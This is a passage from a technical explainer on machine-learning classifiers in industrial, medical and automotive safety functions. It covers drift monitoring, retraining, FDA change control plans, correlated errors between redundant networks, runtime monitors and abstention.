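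Some checks compare recent inputs with those from the original tests, so they do not require the right answers. For the replacement sensor, the device could average 25 independent readings of the empty zone and raise an alarm if the average differs from 0 by more than 0.6. It would detect a shift of 1 about 98 percent of the time. With one check a day, it would raise a false alarm about once a year.

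A camera image has no single value to average, so developers have to choose features to track, such as brightness or the distribution of the model's scores. Snow outside a window may change the brightness without affecting recall. A new dark uniform may cause the model to miss people even though the average image changes very little. An input test can detect a change in conditions, but it can't measure how many people the classifier misses. It also can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same, as with the faster machine.

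Other methods track errors directly. The early drift detection method, which TR 5469 lists among possible approaches, checks whether the distance between errors is shrinking. It requires knowing which answers were wrong and collecting enough errors to establish a normal distance, which takes longer for a more accurate classifier. If that takes 30 errors, a camera with 99 percent recall and one entry an hour will need 3,000 hours, or about four months, before the test can begin.

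Hospitals learn whether a prediction was right only after a delay. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay was one to three days for transfers to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, seven to 30 days for outcomes after a scan, and two to eight weeks for diagnoses. Missing and late inputs were visible immediately, and they increased before or alongside the decline in calibration. They could therefore prompt an earlier investigation, although so far this is only a statistical association, and the rate of false alarms is unknown.

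Field audits, in which experts check a sample of cases, give the most direct estimate but are slow for rare conditions. At the rate in the Indian study, a quarterly sample of 400 images contains only about 13 severe cases. If recall fell from 97 to 90 percent, the sample would still show no misses about one time in four. An alarm set at five or more misses among 60 severe cases would detect the fall about 73 percent of the time, and would go off about 3 percent of the time if recall were still 97 percent. Collecting 60 cases would take about 14 months.

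### What retraining changes

Once a team has found a decline, the obvious response is to retrain the model on newer data. This can break cases that used to work. The invented figures below compare an old and a new model on the same 10,000 entries:

| | New model finds the person | New model misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model finds the person** | 9,860 | 40 |
| **Old model misses the person** | 60 | 40 |

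Misses fall from 100 to 80, so recall improves from 99.0 to 99.2 percent. However, while the new model finds 60 people whom the old one missed, it misses 40 whom the old one found. If 30 of those 40 are standing on ladders, the update has made the camera more dangerous for workers who use ladders. The overall improvement may also be due to chance. If both models were equally good, the 100 entries on which they differ would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6 percent of the time.

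The old model's test results do not automatically apply to the new one, because its parameters are different. The team can run the new model on stored recordings, which may take hours instead of the months it took to collect them. But this is a fair test only if nobody used those recordings to train or choose the new model. If the team retrained because the factory has changed, recordings from before the change no longer represent normal use, so the team also needs new ones. The old recordings are still useful for finding cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

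Retraining may also recover only part of the lost performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared a fixed fraud detector with retrained versions over four successive periods. The fixed model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4 to 9.5 percent higher throughout, but they declined too, and the best reached only 0.22 in the last period. Training on the newest data did not always produce the best F1 score. Drift may not explain the whole decline, because fraud became about a tenth rarer between two of the periods, which lowers precision even for an equally good model.

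For these reasons, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that a laboratory find the cause of a decline before it retrains. If the cause is a dirty lens, for example, the lens needs cleaning, and a model retrained on blurred images might do worse once the lens is clean. The review also recommends a record of every version, a named person to approve each one and a plan for returning to the previous version. TR 5469 calls software updates in functional safety "a significant undertaking" and says designers should consider the update procedure from the earliest stages, including how the system can detect a failed update.

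### Rules for updating a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device in advance. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the federal device law, which Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer does not need one if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that FDA authorised together with the device.

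FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The test protocol must include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer set beforehand. For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might plan to add a new type of camera and promise to release the retrained model only if its recall stays above 95 percent on images from that camera. The guidance does not supply such a figure, so the manufacturer proposes one and FDA reviews it.

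Under the guidance, test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This would prevent the kind of leakage that inflated the bearing scores. The manufacturer need not release a planned update. If it releases one that breaks the plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seize it. The manufacturer should tell users in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance.

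The plan can cover both automatic updates by software, which FDA calls continuous learning, and manual updates. US medical law is therefore more open to learning in service than TR 5469 is, but only within limits that FDA has reviewed.

FDA's August 2025 edition replaced the 2024 text and keeps the three parts. The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and finalising it is a top priority for the agency in fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

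For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates in general. Carmakers need an approved update process and must check before each release whether it affects a function the authorities have approved. If it does, they must return to the approval authority, so the regulation gives them less freedom than a plan that FDA has authorised in advance. ISO/PAS 8800 adds technical guidance for AI. Chen and colleagues describe its lifecycle as including monitoring of AI behaviour in use and continuous learning from real-world data. However, ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification, and following it does not replace the approval of an update.

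### Frozen and continually learning models compared

A model that keeps learning could adjust to a new sensor within days, and it might stop repeating an error soon after someone reports it. The National Academies point out that a single model built to withstand every change may be too conservative to perform well. They recommend research into combining robustness with real-time adaptation, for instance by switching between several models. A factory could switch between two frozen models, one for day and one for night. Developers could test both in advance, though they would also have to test the switch.

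Continual learning depends on feedback, and the feedback on a safety function is skewed toward false alarms. Operators report these because they interrupt work, but they rarely learn of misses. A model trained on their reports would see many examples of false alarms and hardly any of people it failed to detect. It could gradually learn to raise fewer alarms, and the drop in false alarms would look like progress even as recall fell. TR 5469 adds that frequent cases can dominate further learning and steer a model away from rare but real ones. Those rare cases may include the most dangerous situations.

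A model that keeps learning is also harder to test. If it changed after every entry, each version would handle only one real entry before being replaced. Developers could require each version to pass a fixed set of tests before it took over, but each would then be a short-lived frozen model. They would also have to keep every version to reproduce a failure, and cameras that learned separately in 100 factories could no longer share one test record.

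Freezing each release and updating it under supervision is therefore currently the better choice for safety functions. Continual learning makes more sense where the correct answer is known soon after each prediction and the inputs change faster than people can test new releases.

A frozen model needs conditions that stay stable for longer than its tests take. A single factory with one entry an hour needs 3.4 years of testing to support a claim of 99.99 percent recall, but Kopanitsa's models declined within two years. If the factory's conditions changed that quickly, the conditions the test was meant to represent would be gone before it finished.

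## Can redundancy or monitoring make up for a classifier's errors?

A second network or a runtime monitor can catch some of a classifier's errors, but usually far fewer than the 99 percent of failures that engineers assume a comparison between redundant hardware channels catches. In one test, two networks that each misread fewer than one digit in 200 gave the same wrong answer about a hundred times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. A conventional sensor that stops the machine by itself is a better basis for a safety claim, but only where it can recognise the hazard.

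### Two copies of one model

Comparison works well for hardware. In the Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, a safety-rated input module compares redundant signals from the stop button. If the signals disagree, something has failed and the machine stops. This part of the design relies on this comparison for its diagnostic coverage (DC) of at least 99 percent.

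Comparing the two channels does not help when one event, such as an overvoltage, disables both in the same way. Engineers quantify this risk with the common-cause factor, beta, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the redundant channel. The Siemens calculation uses a beta of 10 percent, which Ding and colleagues call conservative.

A developer could run one frozen model on two processors, feed both the same camera image and stop the machine if the answers differ. If a flipped bit changes one processor's answer, the comparison catches the fault. But if the model does not recognise a crouching worker, both processors report an empty zone and the machine keeps running. Because identical models make the same classification errors, their beta factor (the share of failures that affect both channels) is 100 percent for those errors.

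Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, checked the underlying assumption by showing a network the same image 10,000 times, and got the same result every time. They then saw no point in testing a pair of identical networks, because they expected the two to disagree only if there were random hardware upsets.

### Two different networks reading digits

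Doran and Reif tested pairs of different networks instead. The networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Two were fully connected networks, in which every value in one layer feeds every value in the next, and three were convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Within each type, the networks differed only in whether they stored their weights and intermediate results in one bit or two. On its own, each network classified between 98.4 and 99.6 percent of the digits correctly.

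Each pair used two-out-of-two voting, so the system accepted a digit only if both networks output it, and otherwise reported "undecided". The table shows three of the ten pairs, with the share of joint errors expected if the two networks' errors were independent.

| Pair | Error rates of the two networks | Same wrong digit | Both wrong if independent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.024% | 0.73% |
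| Two convolutional | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.002% | 0.46% |
| One of each | 1.51% and 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.006% | 1.52% |

In the convolutional pair, the better network misread 42 of the 10,000 digits. The published rates imply that the other network read 18 of these correctly, gave a different wrong digit for 3, and gave the same wrong digit for 21. Comparing the two outputs cannot detect those last 21 errors, so it caught half of the better network's errors, compared with the 99 percent credited to cross-comparison in hardware. The second network also misread 24 of the 42 digits, so beta, the share of errors common to both networks, was 57 percent.

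Of the 46 undecided digits, the better network alone had classified 25 correctly, so the comparison removed 25 correct answers along with 21 errors. Pairing the better network with a fully connected one removed 25 of the 42 errors but also 127 correct answers, because the two networks differed more.

Both networks had learned from the same 60,000 images, and some digits are so badly written that anyone might misread them. A few of the shared errors may be correct answers to mislabeled images.

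Doran and Reif also added up the scores of two convolutional networks and took the digit with the highest total. For the pair in the table, this raised accuracy to 99.63 percent, better than either network alone. But this method always gave an answer, so it output 37 wrong digits, compared with 21 under two-out-of-two voting. Adding the scores was therefore more accurate than voting but less safe, provided that "undecided" leads to a safe state.

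### Errors that different models share

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment with conventional software, in which 27 programmers from two universities each independently wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways, and networks trained on the same public images may develop similar gaps.

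A developer therefore can't assume that a second model from another supplier will fail independently. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, insurance specialists Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured how strongly the errors of different models correlate. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. The researchers trained on just 2,000 images, tested on 500 and did not optimise accuracy, so the pattern is more useful than the exact values.

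Object detectors show the same pattern. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted the errors that all members of a group shared, both missed objects and false detections. Across the 21 possible pairs, shared errors amounted to 7 to 16 percent of objects. The worst pairs included several from the YOLO family of detectors, and the best combined different architectures. The published figures imply that independent errors would have produced at most about 4 percent for the best pair and 5 percent for the worst.

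Adding more networks helped less and less. One detector got 19.4 percent of objects wrong. Two detectors made errors on the same 9.6 percent of objects, and five on the same 4.4 percent. No voting rule can recover an object that every detector gets wrong. When one detector was given images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, it got 9.7 percent of objects wrong in all five images, so in this test four extra viewpoints helped about as much as adding one different network.

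Networks that use different kinds of sensor should share fewer errors than different networks that use the same camera. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-only network with one that uses only lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in many directions. Both were checked against 187,544 labelled objects in recorded traffic. The last column gives the product of the two miss rates.

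| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The miss rates are high partly because they include hidden objects and objects that a detector found but boxed inaccurately. Within 10 metres, lidar found 72 percent of the objects that the camera missed, so beta, the share of camera misses that lidar also missed, was 28 percent. A vehicle that reacted when either network reported an object would miss about 5 percent of nearby objects. One that reacted only when both did would miss 29 percent, so the voting rule matters at least as much as the second sensor.

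The two sensors also have different weaknesses. The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8 percent of traffic cones, because cones reflect few laser pulses, compared with 2.9 percent of trucks. A developer could use such figures to decide which sensor to trust for which object, but they depend on the two networks, and Cao and colleagues did not count false detections.

Some causes of error affect several sensors at once. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar algorithms can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may overlook a stopped car. They think that using sensors with different operating principles can reduce such common causes but not entirely eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds another cause, software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. Radar helps when the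 sun blinds the camera, but not when old images reach the program that merges the camera and radar data.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant models more different: separate teams, labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, sensors and types of AI. The measurements suggest that these steps lower beta, but none shows a beta near the 10 percent in the Siemens calculation. A developer should therefore measure the joint miss rate directly, by testing the models on the same demands, and not calculate it by multiplying their separate miss rates.

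### What a runtime monitor can notice

A runtime monitor checks the classifier while it works and can trigger a safe state. If a monitor catches a fixed share of the errors in time, then

**residual error = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)**

If a classifier misses 1 percent of people and a monitor catches 90 percent of those misses, the residual miss rate would be 0.1 percent. For the earlier camera with one entry an hour, SIL 1 allows a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, so the monitor would have to catch 99.9 percent of the misses. The monitor will also raise false alarms, stopping the machine when the classifier was right.

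One kind of monitor looks for inputs unlike those the classifier was tested on. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find the gaps in the training data. Suppose a model was trained on pictures of near and distant people by day, but only near people at night. A distant person at night would fall within separate limits on distance and brightness, even though the combination is new. An input monitor can also miss the classifier's errors on familiar scenes.

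Another kind of monitor uses the classifier's own confidence or the activity inside the network. But classifiers are often confident when they are wrong, even on ordinary inputs. Doran and Reif tried a threshold on the gap between the scores of the best and second-best digits. As they raised it, errors fell only slightly and the number of uncertain answers grew.

Output monitors check for implausible results, such as a person who disappears in the middle of a room. This works only if the classifier has detected the person at least once. If it never detects a worker, it keeps reporting the zone as empty, which is a plausible result that the monitor won't flag.

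### The FAME experiment

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests an output monitor in a driving simulator. Its framework, FAME, turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks the network's results. In the experiment, the rule required the network to detect pedestrians up to 30 metres ahead of the car with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. The monitor needed less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the network.

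The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor reported 29 of these, or 93.5 percent. Because there were so few failures, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 79 to 99 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes, which supports a false-alarm rate below 3.6 percent per scene. If a scene lasted five minutes, a rate at that limit would mean a false alarm about every two hours.

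An "error" in this experiment was a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high catch rate easier to achieve. In one of the 29 cases, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell to 0.6 for three images, although it kept detecting the pedestrian. In a more serious case, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking was missing.

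In both failures that the monitor missed, the network classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A program can check this in a simulator, where every object's identity is available to it. On the road, the monitor would itself have to recognise the pedestrian, which the network had failed to do.

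*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) defines errors more narrowly, counting a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside the region that matters for the automated car's path. In the paper's example, the tracking software loses track of a stopped car after it is missed in nine images in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, the sequence would take 1.4 seconds. A monitor that needed two seconds of images to recognise the problem would be too late, so its effective catch rate would be zero.

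The measured catch rates are therefore hard to compare:

| Study | What checks the classifier | What counts as an error | Share caught | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Reif | A second convolutional network | A wrong digit | 50% | 0.25% of answers correct but rejected |
| Doran and Reif | A fully connected network | A wrong digit | 60% | 1.27% of answers correct but rejected |
| Cao and colleagues | A lidar network, within 10 m | An object the camera network misses | 72% | Not measured |
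| Yang and Wang | A rule about confidence over time | A breach of that rule | 94% | No false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes |

### Why the share caught is hard to rely on

A checker may catch a smaller share of a classifier's errors when the classifier improves. In the digit experiment, one of the convolutional networks caught 85 percent of the errors of a fully connected network that was wrong 1.51 percent of the time, leaving a residual error rate of 0.23 percent. The better convolutional network had an error rate nearly three quarters lower, but the same checker caught only 50 percent of its errors, leaving 0.21 percent. Had the checker still caught 85 percent, only about 0.06 percent would have remained. The better network had mostly eliminated the easy errors, which the checker would have caught anyway.

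A monitor does not reduce the amount of testing either. Under the zero-failure rule, developers can claim that it catches more than 99 percent of errors only if it catches all of 299 independent errors. A classifier with 99 percent recall takes about 30,000 demands to make that many errors, and a direct claim of 99.99 percent recall requires the same number of tests. Developers can provoke errors faster with artificial fog or glare, as Yang and Wang did, but this measures the catch rate only for errors caused by fog and glare. A worker in an unfamiliar posture may cause a different kind of error.

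### Abstention

A classifier abstains when it returns "undecided" instead of a category. Doran and Reif point out that most classifiers cannot abstain and always return a category. Developers therefore have to add the option, for instance with a second network or a confidence threshold.

When a classifier abstains by answering "undecided", a safety function has to respond as if a person were present. For a classifier with two categories and a single score, abstaining therefore has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold, because the machine stops for doubtful scores as well as high ones. Abstention helps only if it uses additional information, such as another network's output or a check for unfamiliar images.

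Stopping a machine whenever the classifiers are undecided can greatly reduce its availability. Suppose a factory camera takes one picture a second and is undecided on 0.46 percent of them, as the two convolutional networks were. The machine would run for about 3.6 minutes between stops, and if each restart took a minute, it would stand still for 22 percent of the time. At 1.52 percent, the rate of the more different pair, it would stand still for 48 percent. Real pictures of an empty floor are probably easier to classify than handwritten digits, and the system could wait for several doubtful pictures in a row before stopping, though it would then react more slowly.

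A milder response to doubt can save some of that time. The machine might slow down instead of stopping, or the system might fall back on a cruder rule. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of a car that, when its pedestrian detector is unsure about an object, treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than eight feet tall. This rule would be much too cautious if applied to every object, but it is tolerable for the few doubtful ones. It gives no protection when the detector is confidently wrong, because the car doesn't apply it then.

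Abstention also needs a safe state that does not depend on the classifier's answer. A press can stop, and an aircraft warning system can leave the decision to the pilots as long as they know it has abstained. The walking robot in Ding and colleagues' cell has to keep balancing after a stop command, so even a perfectly timed stop relies on the robot's control software, which has no certified safety figure.

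### A conventional sensor that carries the safety claim

Ding and colleagues avoid having to prove a complex sensor safe by leaving it out of their safety calculation. A certified light curtain and a safety controller detect anyone who enters the robot's cell and stop the robot. The robot also has a lidar that makes it halt in front of obstacles, but nobody has established this function's performance level (PL), diagnostic coverage (DC) or independence, so they treat it only as an addition.

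A classifier can replace the lidar in this design, like the camera at usage level C that slows a robot when someone approaches. If the camera misses someone, the curtain still stops the robot. The classifier's recall then affects how often production stops, and the safety claim depends on hardware whose failure rates engineers can calculate.

According to Morikawa and Matsubara, developers can treat a machine-learning component as not safety-related if a monitoring channel is sufficiently independent of it. The monitoring channel then takes over the whole original SIL or ASIL. Engineers must first find and remove common causes of failure and any ways in which a failure of one channel could spread to the other.

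Yang and Wang suggest a different division for cars, in which a network in an ASIL D function works with a monitor developed to a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 allows developers to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements, for instance with ASIL B for each. But the network must then meet its own ASIL B requirement, and developers add a monitor because that is hard to show. Morikawa and Matsubara's division places stricter requirements on the monitor but none on the network.

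Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more different networks without a conventional channel. ISO 26262 does not require protection against three or more simultaneous independent hardware faults because they are so unlikely, and Morikawa and Matsubara believe the same could hold for errors of networks that work independently. But the best group of three detectors in Nagao and Machida's test still shared errors on more than 5 percent of objects, which is evidence against such independence. Morikawa and Matsubara add that each network may still need protection against systematic failures at the original level.

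The classifier must not be able to overrule the conventional sensor. Suppose a conveyor carries pallets through a light curtain, and the factory lets a camera cancel the stop when it recognises a pallet. If a person enters once an hour and the camera misclassifies 1 percent of people as pallets, it will wrongly cancel a stop once in 100 hours on average, which is 10⁻² dangerous failures per hour, however reliable the curtain is. A camera that can only add stops does not change the curtain's failure rate.

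### Hazards that only a classifier can recognise

Salay and Czarnecki call the design with a conventional channel a safety envelope. Its main condition, they say, is that engineers can make the safety requirement stricter until they can specify it completely without machine learning. For a car that has to avoid pedestrians, the stricter requirement might be to avoid every object. A conventional program can then detect objects, and the network only has to recognise which of them are pedestrians so that the car can drive more smoothly. Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as a zero error rate, which is too optimistic because a laser scanner can fail or have a blind spot. But engineers have established methods for estimating or measuring such failures and blind spots.

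The stricter requirement can also defeat the purpose of the classifier. TR 5469 notes that if the limits are too simple, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter. A factory where pallets pass every minute cannot stop for every object, and it bought the camera to tell pallets from people. The factory may be able to change the hazard, for example by sending pallets through an opening too small for a person. If it can't, the safety function still depends on the classifier to tell people from pallets.

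For some hazards, no stricter requirement exists. A laser scanner can locate a runway sign but cannot identify it as a No Entry sign. An aircraft that stopped at every sign would never reach the runway. Designers could compare the aircraft's position with a map of the signs, but this fails if the map is out of date or someone has put up a temporary sign. Here, the pilots are the second channel.

Without pilots or a map, the second channel would have to be another classifier. TR 5469 says that when a safety argument relies on redundant networks, it is relevant to show by simulation that they have no common-cause failures. But a simulation can reveal only the causes that someone has included in it. To meet even the lenient runway target of one missed sign in 5,000, two networks that each miss 1 percent of signs could share no more than 2 percent of their misses. Doran and Reif's two convolutional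 networks shared about half of their misses.
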